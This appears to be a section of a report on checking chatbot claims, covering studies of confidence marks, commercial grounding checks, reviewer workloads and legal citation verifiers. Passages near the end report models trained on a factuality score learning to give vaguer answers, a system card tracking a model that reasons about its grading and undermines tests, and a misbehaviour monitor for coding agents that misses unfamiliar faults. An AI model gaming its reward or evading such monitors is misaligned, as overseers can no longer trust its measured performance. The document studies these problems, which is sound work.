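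Other marks depend on a verdict or confidence score for each claim. A designer can colour a phrase, underline it, print a number beside it, or label a whole sentence as having low, medium or high support. Some systems mark only the doubtful text, while others colour everything on a scale from red to green. The wording can also express doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but the deadline may be in early October."

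Source links are different because they don't require a verdict on the claim. A link gives the reader somewhere to check the claim, but it doesn't mean that anyone has done so.

### What an unmarked sentence suggests

If a system marks only doubtful claims, readers may assume that it has verified the rest. But an unmarked claim may have had too little evidence to trigger a flag, or may never have reached the verifier because an earlier step dropped it, and readers can't tell such a claim from a verified one.

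Readers can reasonably trust unmarked claims somewhat more than unchecked ones. In the earlier example with 50 false claims in 1,000, the verifier left 865 claims unflagged, and 10 of those were false. An unmarked claim therefore had a 1.2% chance of being false, compared with 5% before the check.

Marking doubtful claims may lead readers to stop checking unmarked ones altogether. Suppose a text contains 50 errors, and readers would catch 10 without marks and believe the other 40. If a verifier marks 40 of the errors, these readers will believe the 10 it missed, plus any whose marks they ignore. They are still better off unless they ignore more than three-quarters of the 40 correct marks. But if the verifier catches only 39% of errors, as the heart-guideline system did, readers have to heed more than half of the correct marks to avoid believing more errors than they would without marks.

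In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people who tried a tool for highlighting doubtful passages described this problem. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But another spent extra effort on the unmarked parts in case the tool had missed something.

Colouring every checked phrase would help readers distinguish phrases that passed from those nobody checked, but it would also clutter the page.

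### Trust, checking and correct judgement

Studies of marks measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: trust, checking and correct judgement. Trust is how reliable people say the answer or the system is. Checking is what they do to verify the answer, such as opening a source. Correct judgement means believing the true claims and rejecting the false ones. A voter could trust an answer more and open a link, but still believe the wrong registration deadline and register too late.

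Raising readers' trust in an answer is an improvement only if the answer is reliable. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several kinds of mark on chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics. Labels showing confidence or sources got the best ratings for trust and perceived accuracy, but the differences between marks were small and largely disappeared once participants learned which answers were correct. The average accuracy rating was 3.78 for correct answers and 3.63 for incorrect ones, so people could barely tell the two apart.

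### Colouring every phrase

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people rate different ways of marking an answer, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants read an answer about Beyoncé's films beside a source text. The researchers had written the answer and made about half of it wrong. Participants rated the unmarked answer first, then six marked versions, three with marks on whole phrases and three with marks on single terms. The second experiment used a medical question and a question about human resources.

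These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the plain answer and the three versions with marks on phrases:

| Version | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only weak phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
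| Score beside each phrase | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |

All three versions raised trust in both experiments, and participants preferred the one that coloured every phrase. In the first experiment, they also found that version easier to check than the plain answer, but in the second the difference could be due to chance. Too many marks can make an answer harder to check. In the second experiment, where one of the answers had 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first experiment, printing a score beside every term lowered the ease rating to 3.57.

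The marks raised trust in the system even though half of its answer was wrong. Most participants had noticed that the plain answer was inaccurate, and they may have given the system credit for pointing out its own errors. The few who had thought it accurate (17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second) trusted the system less after seeing the marks. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that marks move trust in the right direction. However, unusually high or low first ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate something again, so some of this shift might have happened without the marks.

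Everyone saw the plain version first, so they knew the text better by the time they rated the marks. The experiments did not test whether people judged claims more accurately with the marks. The researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment and by comparison with a correct answer in the second, so neither experiment shows how people react to a real verifier's mistakes.

### Highlighting, removing or blurring

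In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) measured readers' judgement. They asked 148 employees of their company to imagine they were journalists using an AI system's answers to write biographies. Each participant read four biographies by ChatGPT, each with a link to the person's Wikipedia page. On average, 43% of the facts in the biographies were wrong. After reading each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct.

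Five groups saw different versions of the biographies. The researchers put "[..]" where they removed a weak claim. To blur one, they used vaguer wording, such as "another country in the 1950s" for "Paris in 1950".

| Version | Trust (1 to 5) | Opened the Wikipedia link | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 58% | 78% |
| Weak claims highlighted | 3.23 | 37% | 66% |
| Strong claims highlighted | 3.31 | 60% | 78% |
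| Weak claims removed | 3.87 | 59% | 86% |
| Weak claims blurred | 3.87 | 56% | 90% |

Hiding weak claims, by removing or blurring them, raised trust significantly compared with all three other versions. People also judged significantly more statements correctly when weak claims were hidden than when they were highlighted, although the advantage over the plain version could be due to chance. Highlighting weak claims in a warning colour did not lead more people to open the link to the source. The share who opened it was lower, at 37%, but that difference could also be due to chance.

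The highlighted biography contained everything in the shortened one, plus the removed claims. A reader who rejected every highlighted claim would have done as well as one who rejected every claim missing from the shortened biography. The gap between 66% and 86% therefore comes from how people used the highlighting.

The labels came from human annotators, so the study did not test verifier errors. The researchers also corrected the blurred wording by hand. With accurate labels, a reader could judge every statement correctly by believing what was left and rejecting what was missing. If half the statements were false and the labels came from the earlier example verifier, a reader who did the same would be right 85% of the time and would have little reason to suspect the other 15% of their judgments.

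The biographies also favoured hiding because participants had almost never heard of the people described, so they were unlikely to notice if something important was missing. Do and Geyer warn that their findings do not apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human checking.

Other kinds of mark have had better results. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), whom Do and Geyer cite, found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance and improved people's judgements. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested an indicator of "provenance density", which is meant to show how much of a text has a traceable source. People rated true and invented texts about the same without the indicator, but with it their ratings differed by 1.82 standard deviations, a very large gap and a wider one than with a plain label saying that AI was involved. Readers can distinguish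 true texts from invented ones this well only if the indicator distinguishes them equally well.

### Whether marks lead people to check

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, studied 26 creative professionals, including journalists and film-makers, who were editing scripts about climate change. An AI tool gave them suggestions with quotations from 162 research documents. Each person spent 20 minutes with numbered citations alone and 20 minutes with both citations and coloured underlines. Green meant a close match between the quotation and its source, yellow a partial match, and red a weak one. Clicking on a quotation opened the source at the relevant passage.

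With the underlines, people hovered over citations an average of 21.35 times, up from 3.46, and trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. But 525 of the 555 hovers were over the underlines, which the plain version did not have, and hovers over the numbered citations fell to about 1.2 per person. People opened sources an average of 2.58 times with underlines and 1.77 times without, but this difference could be due to chance. The underlines, especially the low-confidence ones, clearly attracted attention, but they may not have led to much more reading.

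The yellow and red marks were mostly accurate. The tool underlined 84 of its 1,340 quotations in these colors, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of the 84 were wrong. Of those 79, 37 were invented, 36 had the wrong source and six were paraphrases. The researchers did not check the quotations marked green, so nobody knows how many errors the tool missed. Green also showed only that the words matched the source. One participant complained of outdated sources, and an accurate quotation from an outdated report would still be green.

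Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people noticed the wrong quotations or whether the final scripts were more accurate, so the rise in trust is hard to interpret.

A much larger experiment found that marks can lower trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The nine questions covered topics such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same information, but its presentation varied.

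Source links raised people's trust in an answer and their willingness to share it, and broken or invented links did so just as much. Highlighting uncertain passages lowered both, though less when the display also highlighted confident passages in green. People also clicked less and spent less time on highlighted answers than on plain ones. They may have given up on the highlighted answers instead of checking them.

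These results may differ from Do and colleagues' because of what people believed beforehand. Most of the IBM employees had a source text beside the answer and could see that the answer was poor, so the marks confirmed what they already knew. The people in Li and Aral's experiment read plausible answers, and the marks gave them a new reason for doubt. Most chatbot users are in the same position as the people in Li and Aral's experiment. Their loss of trust is desirable only if the marked passages are really weaker, which this experiment did not test.

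U-Lens ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains what might be wrong with each one, and suggests how to check it. Mei and colleagues compared it with simple labels of low, medium or high support on every sentence. Eighteen regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, each used both versions. They had to prepare an AI-written answer for a teammate and could make only five checks.

| Measure | Support labels | U-Lens |
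|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on claims with no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgements on the claims checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens led people to the errors, but the study does not show that they became better at recognising errors. The figures for checks and judgements fit 16 participants, not 18, so the analysis may have left out two people.

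The comparison also suggests why simple labels often disappoint. Participants said the labels marked too many sentences and left them to work out what was wrong. Thirteen of the 18 said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, but six worried about reading in fragments or losing their overall understanding of the text. The task also required everyone to make five checks, which a reader at home might not bother to do.

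### Evidence from news items

Two longer-running lines of research concern news rather than answers readers request from a model. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. ChatGPT 3.5 produced the AI fact checks.

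That model correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true ones, it labelled only three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. The AI checks did not improve it. The estimated change was a drop of 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while human-written fact checks raised discernment by 18 points.

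Some of the AI's verdicts misled readers. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when the AI wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when the AI was unsure about them. The second result matters for chatbot answers because "not enough evidence" is one of the most common verdicts, and some readers may take it to mean that a claim is probably true.

The overall result applies less well to chatbot answers. The AI was an old model that could not recognise most true headlines, and a current verifier with web search should do better. Political headlines also involve loyalties, which a question about a registration deadline does not. On the other hand, half of the headlines were false, compared with perhaps one in twenty claims in a chatbot's answer, so the same verifier's flags would be right less often in ordinary use.

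*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people judge news without AI help after they have had it. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions. They judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-made, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot tried to persuade them of the right answer. The researchers had removed the six items it got wrong in testing, so the study did not test the effect of bad advice.

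Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the conversations. But when people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The whole decline was in spotting fake items. Some people did not notice any decline, and 18 of the 67 became more convinced over the month that the AI was teaching them.

This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, was only 6.8 points lower in week 4, which could be due to chance. People may have been tired after the conversations, or may have relied on the chatbot briefly and then recovered. No group did the same tasks without AI, so the decline might have happened anyway.

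A coloured phrase is also much less persuasive than a conversation of up to nine rounds, but both give people the result of a check without requiring them to do one. Rani and colleagues found that people did better alone on fake items when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although this was only a correlation. A mark that shows what to check, as U-Lens does, may therefore preserve more skill than a bare colour, but none of these studies tested this.

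### Hiding or marking

The argument for hiding doubtful claims is that it does not rely on readers to check them. Readers often do not open sources, and marks can lower trust in an answer without leading anyone to check it. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people who never saw the weak claims made better judgements than people who saw them highlighted.

The argument for marking doubtful claims rather than deleting them is that verifiers make mistakes. Readers can still use a true claim that was wrongly marked, but they can't recover a fact or warning that the software has deleted. Sometimes the doubtful claim is the one the reader needs. If the software deletes a voter registration deadline, for example, the remaining answer may contain no errors, but it no longer gives the voter the date.

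The better choice depends partly on how often the flags are right. The example verifier flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones. Hiding them all loses the 95 true claims. Marking them all lets readers keep some of those, but they will also believe some of the 40 false ones. Let *M* be the harm when a reader believes a false claim and *L* the loss when a reader goes without a true one. If readers still believe a share *u* of the marked true claims and *v* of the marked false ones, marking is better when

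*M*/*L* < (95/40) × (*u*/*v*).

If readers cannot tell which flags are justified, *u* equals *v*, and marking is better only when a false belief does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a lost truth. If they check sources and are three times as likely to believe the true claims as the false ones, the limit rises to about 7. For the script-editing tool, only five of the 84 flags were wrong, so the ratio falls from 95/40 to 5/79. Hiding or replacing those quotations would be better than marking them unless a false quotation did very little harm or readers were extremely good at spotting false ones.

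An operator can also handle a claim according to its verdict. When strong evidence contradicts a claim and the verifier's flags are usually right, it makes sense to remove the claim and leave a visible sign that something is missing. Most of the six people Do and Geyer interviewed while designing their study preferred such a sign to silent removal. Do and Geyer also suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by moving the mouse over it.

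When the verdict is "not enough evidence", many of the flagged claims will be true, so the case for leaving them in place is stronger. The mark should make clear that the check found no support, since a vague "unsure" may make a false claim more believable. It should also include a working link to a source where the reader can check the claim. For the voter, that source is the election office's page on registration deadlines.

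## Running the checks in a live service

A chatbot user expects an answer within seconds, but a thorough verifier may need longer to search the web and read what it finds. An operator has to decide when to run the checks, how many flags to send to human reviewers, and how to detect when the checks stop working.

### When to run the check

The check can run while the model is writing the answer, before the user sees it, on request after the user sees it, or later on a sample of past answers.

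| When the check runs | Delay for the user | Answers to pay for | Effect of a missed error | Effect of a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before display | The whole answer plus the check | All | The user sees the error unmarked | The user loses a true claim or the whole answer |
| During writing | One sentence plus the check | All | The user sees the error unmarked | The answer stops or changes partway through |
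| On request | None until the user asks | Few | The user may trust the error more | The user doubts a true claim but can still read it |
| Offline, on a sample | None | A sample | The operator underestimates the error rate | The operator overestimates the error rate |

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives Google's own design figure of under half a second for the delay when its service checks text against supplied documents. Suppose a model writes eight sentences at one per second, and each check takes half a second. If the service checks only the finished answer, the user sees nothing for 8.5 seconds. If it releases each sentence as soon as it passes, the first appears after 1.5 seconds and the last after 8.5.

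Checking an answer while the model is writing it means judging each sentence without the later ones, which may qualify it. The service also cannot take back text that the user has already read. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), software monitors two of the GPT-5.6 models for dangerous content as they write and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Stopping makes sense for instructions nobody should have, but a voter whose answer stops before giving the registration deadline still needs the date.

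Thorough checks are too expensive to run on every answer. The document-reading verifier that Huang and colleagues built cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. At that price, checking 20,000 answers a day, with eight claims each, would cost about $186,000 a day, while checking a daily sample of 500 would cost about $4,600. If 5% of the sampled answers contained a major error, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 7%.

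A check that runs only on request costs little to run, mainly because few people use it. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source link, and a voter who doesn't doubt a date has no reason to request a check. For many services, it makes sense to run a fast check before display and a thorough one on a sample, to see how many errors the fast check misses.

### What the large providers offer

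Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell checks that compare an answer with documents the operator supplies.

| Product | What it compares | What it returns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | An answer with a source and the user's question | Scores for grounding and relevance | Available in November 2026 |
| Microsoft groundedness detection | An answer or summary with supplied sources | A verdict, with an optional explanation or corrected text | Available in May 2026, with correction still in preview |
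| Google check grounding | A text with up to 200 supplied passages | An overall score, citations and optional scores for each sentence | Available in July 2026 |
| Gemini double-check | Statements in a chatbot answer with Google Search results | Green or orange highlights and links | Missing from Google's help page by October 2026 |

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores for an answer. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the answer, and the relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question. The operator sets a minimum for each. If an answer scores below either minimum, the software can replace it with a prepared message or only report the result.

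In one of Amazon's examples, a bank's documents list a charge of 23.99% for late credit card payments. An answer that gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge counts as ungrounded, although the number appears in the source. A simple search for matching numbers would miss this error.

Amazon offers two versions of the check. The Classic version lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, which the Standard version allows. In the relevance check, one relevant passage makes the whole answer count as relevant. When users see the answer as the model writes it, the software can therefore label it irrelevant only after they have received all of it.

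Google's check treats each sentence as one claim and requires the passages to support all of it. Google tested the text "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" against passages about the film. The second sentence received no citation, even though Winslet did star in the film, and the overall score was 0.54. Google says this score roughly approximates the share of claims that have support. A single error therefore has less effect on a longer answer. If one sentence in eight lacks support, the share is about 0.88, and the answer would pass a cut-off of 0.7. An operator who wants to catch single errors should use the scores for individual sentences instead.

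Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode, which returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded", and a slower mode that explains its verdicts. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live services and the slower one for development. The feature supports only English.

Microsoft's optional correction feature rewrites an answer to match the source. The company announced it in September 2024 in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, and still labelled it a preview in May 2026. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the chatbot answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." It matches the source's number but drops the date, so a customer who asked in 2026 could mistake a two-year-old rate for the current one. The Decoder's *Microsoft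 unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft presents the feature as a way to align text with its sources, not as a guarantee of accuracy.

Gemini's double-check feature searched the web when users requested it. According to Google's help page *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* in October 2024, green meant that the search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. Users therefore could not tell from the colour alone whether the search had found contradictory content or no evidence. Two years later, the same page, now called *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covered only links to sources. Google does not appear to have announced that it withdrew the feature.

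The guides to the three commercial checks explain scores and settings but give no rates of false flags or missed errors. Operators have to measure these rates on answers from their own services.

### How AI laboratories measure errors in real traffic

AI laboratories use slower verifiers offline to compare models. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for factual errors in the answers.

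The same kind of measurement can show whether a model reduced its errors by saying less. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of claims were wrong for o3, an older reasoning model, and 4.5% for its GPT-5 successor. The average number of correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so most of the improvement came from greater accuracy.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, after removing identifying details. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but the share of answers with an error fell by only 3%. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

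This can happen if the first figure means that 23% fewer claims were wrong. Suppose, for example, that the old model made 20 claims per answer and 5% of them were wrong. If errors were independent, 64% of its answers would contain at least one. A new model that made about 25 claims per answer, with 3.85% of them wrong, would lower that to 62%, a relative fall of 3%. A reader who relies on single facts benefits from the new model, but one who needs a whole answer to be free of errors hardly does.

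Conversations with reported errors also favour new models, because OpenAI selected them for mistakes that earlier models made. A new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but on different questions, would look better on this set. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measures how often a model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the specific error that a user reported. The selection affects the second measure especially strongly. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

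The verifier's own mistakes can make a model's improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the verifier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If 3.2% of a model's claims are false, the verifier will flag about 4.5% of all claims. If a new model halves the share of false claims to 1.6%, the share flagged will fall only to about 3.2%, because most of the remaining flags are on true claims.

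Preparing the data can also create false flags. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had caused some of the flags. Outsiders cannot easily check such explanations. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

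### How many reviewers a service needs

The number of reviewers depends on four quantities:

reviewers = answers per day × share flagged × minutes per review / minutes each reviewer works.

Suppose a service gives 20,000 answers a day and sends 3% of them to human reviewers. Each review takes four minutes, as it did for people who had evidence in the Google DeepMind study, and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews. Reviewing the 600 flagged answers takes 2,400 minutes, which requires 6.7 reviewers. Seven reviewers can check 630 answers a day. Keeping seven on duty every day of the week requires about ten people who each work five days.

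The reviewers have little spare capacity. Even if flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, chance alone will push the number above the 630 they can review on about one day in nine. If the share of flagged answers rises to 4%, the service will receive 800 a day and the backlog will grow by 170 a day. After five days, 850 answers will be waiting, and a new one will wait more than a day for review.

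The operator can respond to a backlog in several ways:

- Keep holding the answers. This suits a report due next week, but a chatbot user will have left.
- Release the excess without review. If 30% of flags are right, 170 unreviewed answers will include about 51 with real errors.
- Release only the answers least likely to be wrong. If each has a 10% chance of containing an error, about 17 of the 170 will.
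- Ask reviewers to work faster. Seven people can review 800 answers at just over three minutes each, but they may miss more errors.
- Withhold the excess and send a link to a reliable source, such as the election office's page.

The operator should choose among these before a backlog forms. Otherwise the reviewers may end up making the choice themselves by rushing.

A 3% share also requires a selective verifier. The earlier example verifier flags 135 of every 1,000 claims. If the flags were independent, it would flag at least one claim in about 69% of eight-claim answers. Reviewing those answers at four minutes each would take 153 people. A large service can therefore send reviewers only a small part of its output, such as answers about medicines or voting, or claims that are especially likely to be false.

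### Monitoring the checks after launch

A verifier can become less reliable without any change to its software. If an election office moves a deadline and the service keeps an old copy of the page, the verifier will flag correct answers and accept outdated ones. A sudden rise in flags on one subject may reveal this. But if the chatbot reads the same old copy, its answers will agree with the verifier's evidence and the verifier won't flag them. One remedy is to ask a fixed set of questions every day and have a person keep the correct answers up to date. Full Fact's 22 daily questions to chatbots work in a similar way.

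Changes to the model or the verifier require new tests, and even a routine settings change can affect scores. AWS warns that the Classic and Standard versions of its check can score the same answer differently. If an operator updates a guardrail through the AWS API and leaves out the version setting, the check reverts to Classic.

An operator can test a new model on old traffic before release. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by taking past conversations with GPT-5.5, having the new model regenerate the last answer, and labelling the results automatically. To test the method, it also regenerated answers with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with real traffic. For deception and similar faults, including invented facts, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so the method can detect large changes in a model's behaviour but not small ones. It also misses changes in what users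 ask, which OpenAI notes can make the forecasts less accurate.

New kinds of error can escape a review queue set up for familiar ones. At OpenAI, software rates the misbehaviour of its coding agents from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI tested how the software would rate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from its instructions. Of the cases it had rated 3 before the change, the software still rated 95% at 2 or higher but fewer than half at 3, so most would have missed the main review. A fact-checking queue that takes only the highest-scoring flags could have the same weakness, which is one reason to audit a random sample as well.

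Operators should also watch the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject. Suppose 30% of flags are right, and reviewers reject 90% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. The override rate is then about 65%. If it falls to about 44%, the verifier may have improved, with 55% of its flags now right, or it may be no better and reviewers may now reject only 60% of its wrong flags.

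The operator cannot tell which of these explanations is right from the override rate alone, but can test them by attaching false flags to some claims known to be true and mixing those claims into the queue. If reviewers still reject 90% of those flags, the verifier has probably improved. If they reject only 60%, they have begun to over-rely on the verifier.

### Using verdicts to train the model

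Verdicts can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score is the share of claims that the verifier accepts, a model can raise it by making vaguer claims, without learning any more facts. Suppose a model gives Marie Curie's birth year correctly 60% of the time. Stating an exact year then scores 0.6 on average, while "born in the 1860s" might score 0.95 and "Curie was a person" scores 1.

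*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 paper from Meta, reports this problem. When the researchers used an automatic factuality score directly as the reward, their model learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. They then rewarded detail and relevance as well as accuracy, and the resulting model's hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, while its answers became 23% more detailed.

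Jiang and colleagues' 2025 rewriting model produced a similar case, an uninformative claim about a birthday. Amatya and colleagues found padding in 2026 that such training could also reward, although they did not train models on the scores.

Rewarding detail creates the opposite incentive, to write longer answers, because they have more chances to earn points. OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The correction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and GPT-6 Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI does not mention the penalty in the models' prompts.

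A model may also reason about how it will be graded. The Astra system card tracks this in the model's written reasoning, and separately tracks cases where the model acts on such reasoning and undermines the test. Measuring progress with a verifier that was not used in training is a useful precaution. Similarly, when OpenAI tests resistance to harmful requests, it takes half of the prompts from an attacking model that it did not use to create training data. For factual claims, people should also check whether the answers remain specific and useful.

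Training the verifier on reviewers' decisions can improve it, but can also reinforce its mistakes. If reviewers see the verdict first and correct only 40% of the wrong ones, the other 60% will enter the training data as confirmed. Reviewers also see mostly flagged claims, so few of their decisions cover errors that the verifier missed. The training data should therefore include randomly chosen claims that people judged without seeing a verdict.

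### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. A chatbot that answers general questions would not usually fall into this class just because it makes factual errors. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

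- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

At least two qualified people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

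None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same 2027 date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit decisions.

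Article 14 requires that people be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and no test for it. Awareness may not be enough, since even people who earned more for accurate judgements followed wrong verdicts in the Google DeepMind study. An operator can test its oversight by planting errors and recording how many its reviewers catch. Reviewers also need the time and authority to reject a verdict.

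## Use in courts, scholarly publishing and medical records

Lawyers, researchers and doctors put their names to documents that other people rely on, and many of these documents are now written with help from language models. Legal drafts can be checked against court decisions, research papers against catalogues of published work, and medical notes against the patient's record.

### Finding a case and reading it

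American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives the volume, the series of printed decisions and the first page, so software can look it up. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had ChatGPT models draft legal documents, and one draft gave that citation for a case called In re Grand Jury Subpoenas. The case on that page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., so the citation was false even though the page exists.

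Checking whether a real case supports a lawyer's point is much harder than checking whether the case exists. In a 2025 filing, a lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin for the rule that someone suing for defamation must show exactly what was said and where it came from. The case is real, but the decision contains no such rule. A checker can find this out only by reading the whole decision and separating what the court ruled from what the two sides argued.

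People can also correct the errors that are easy to check and leave the rest. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's subcommittee on AI, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, but the filing described them inaccurately. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

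### What the software catches

To test verifiers on legal citations, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of rulings by language models, which they checked by hand. Each model could search a legal database and the web, in up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 caught the most errors:

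| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| Invented case, or a real citation with the wrong name | Over 80% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95.2% |
| Real case, misdescribed ruling | 83.2% |
| Real case, wrong page number | 52.8% |

The result for misdescribed rulings is probably too favourable. Of the 300 model-written descriptions, 258 were false, so a verifier that rejected every description would have scored well. The result for page numbers is low partly because about a fifth of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The standard page numbers often appear only in commercial databases.

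GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Opus 4.8.

About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were false, far more than in most real filings. If one in 15 were false and the rate of false flags stayed the same, about 13% of GPT-5's flags and 41% of Claude Code's would be right. A clerk using GPT-5 would then look up seven or eight flagged citations to find each real error.

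Many false flags come from gaps in the database. The test set included 132 genuine citations that the free database CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, apparently treating a missing record as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25%. It confirmed 40 of the others by searching elsewhere and left 33 unresolved, which is the right verdict when there isn't enough evidence.

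Long documents are another problem. GPT-5 used all 30 steps on nearly 30% of the excerpts, although half contained no more than two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations. The software did find more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, before they could have used a chatbot.

*Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (Georgia Tech, 2026) describes a tool from two Georgia Tech master's students that checks a whole court filing in about eight minutes. The tool extracts the citations, checks that each case exists, and then checks whether the case supports the text. It is built on Mellea, an IBM framework in which programmers write rules for a model's output as ordinary code. If an output breaks a rule, the framework makes the model try again. This helps with the format of an answer, but a correctly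 formatted answer can still be wrong about a case.

The students tested the tool on 26 public court filings that contained false citations. The October 2026 announcement gives no rate of missed errors or false flags, so a law firm could not yet judge how far to trust the tool. The students also released a test dataset, which should let others measure those rates.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, maintains the most widely used count of AI fabrications in court, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that the court ignored.

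The count of AI hallucination cases stood at 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British count, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

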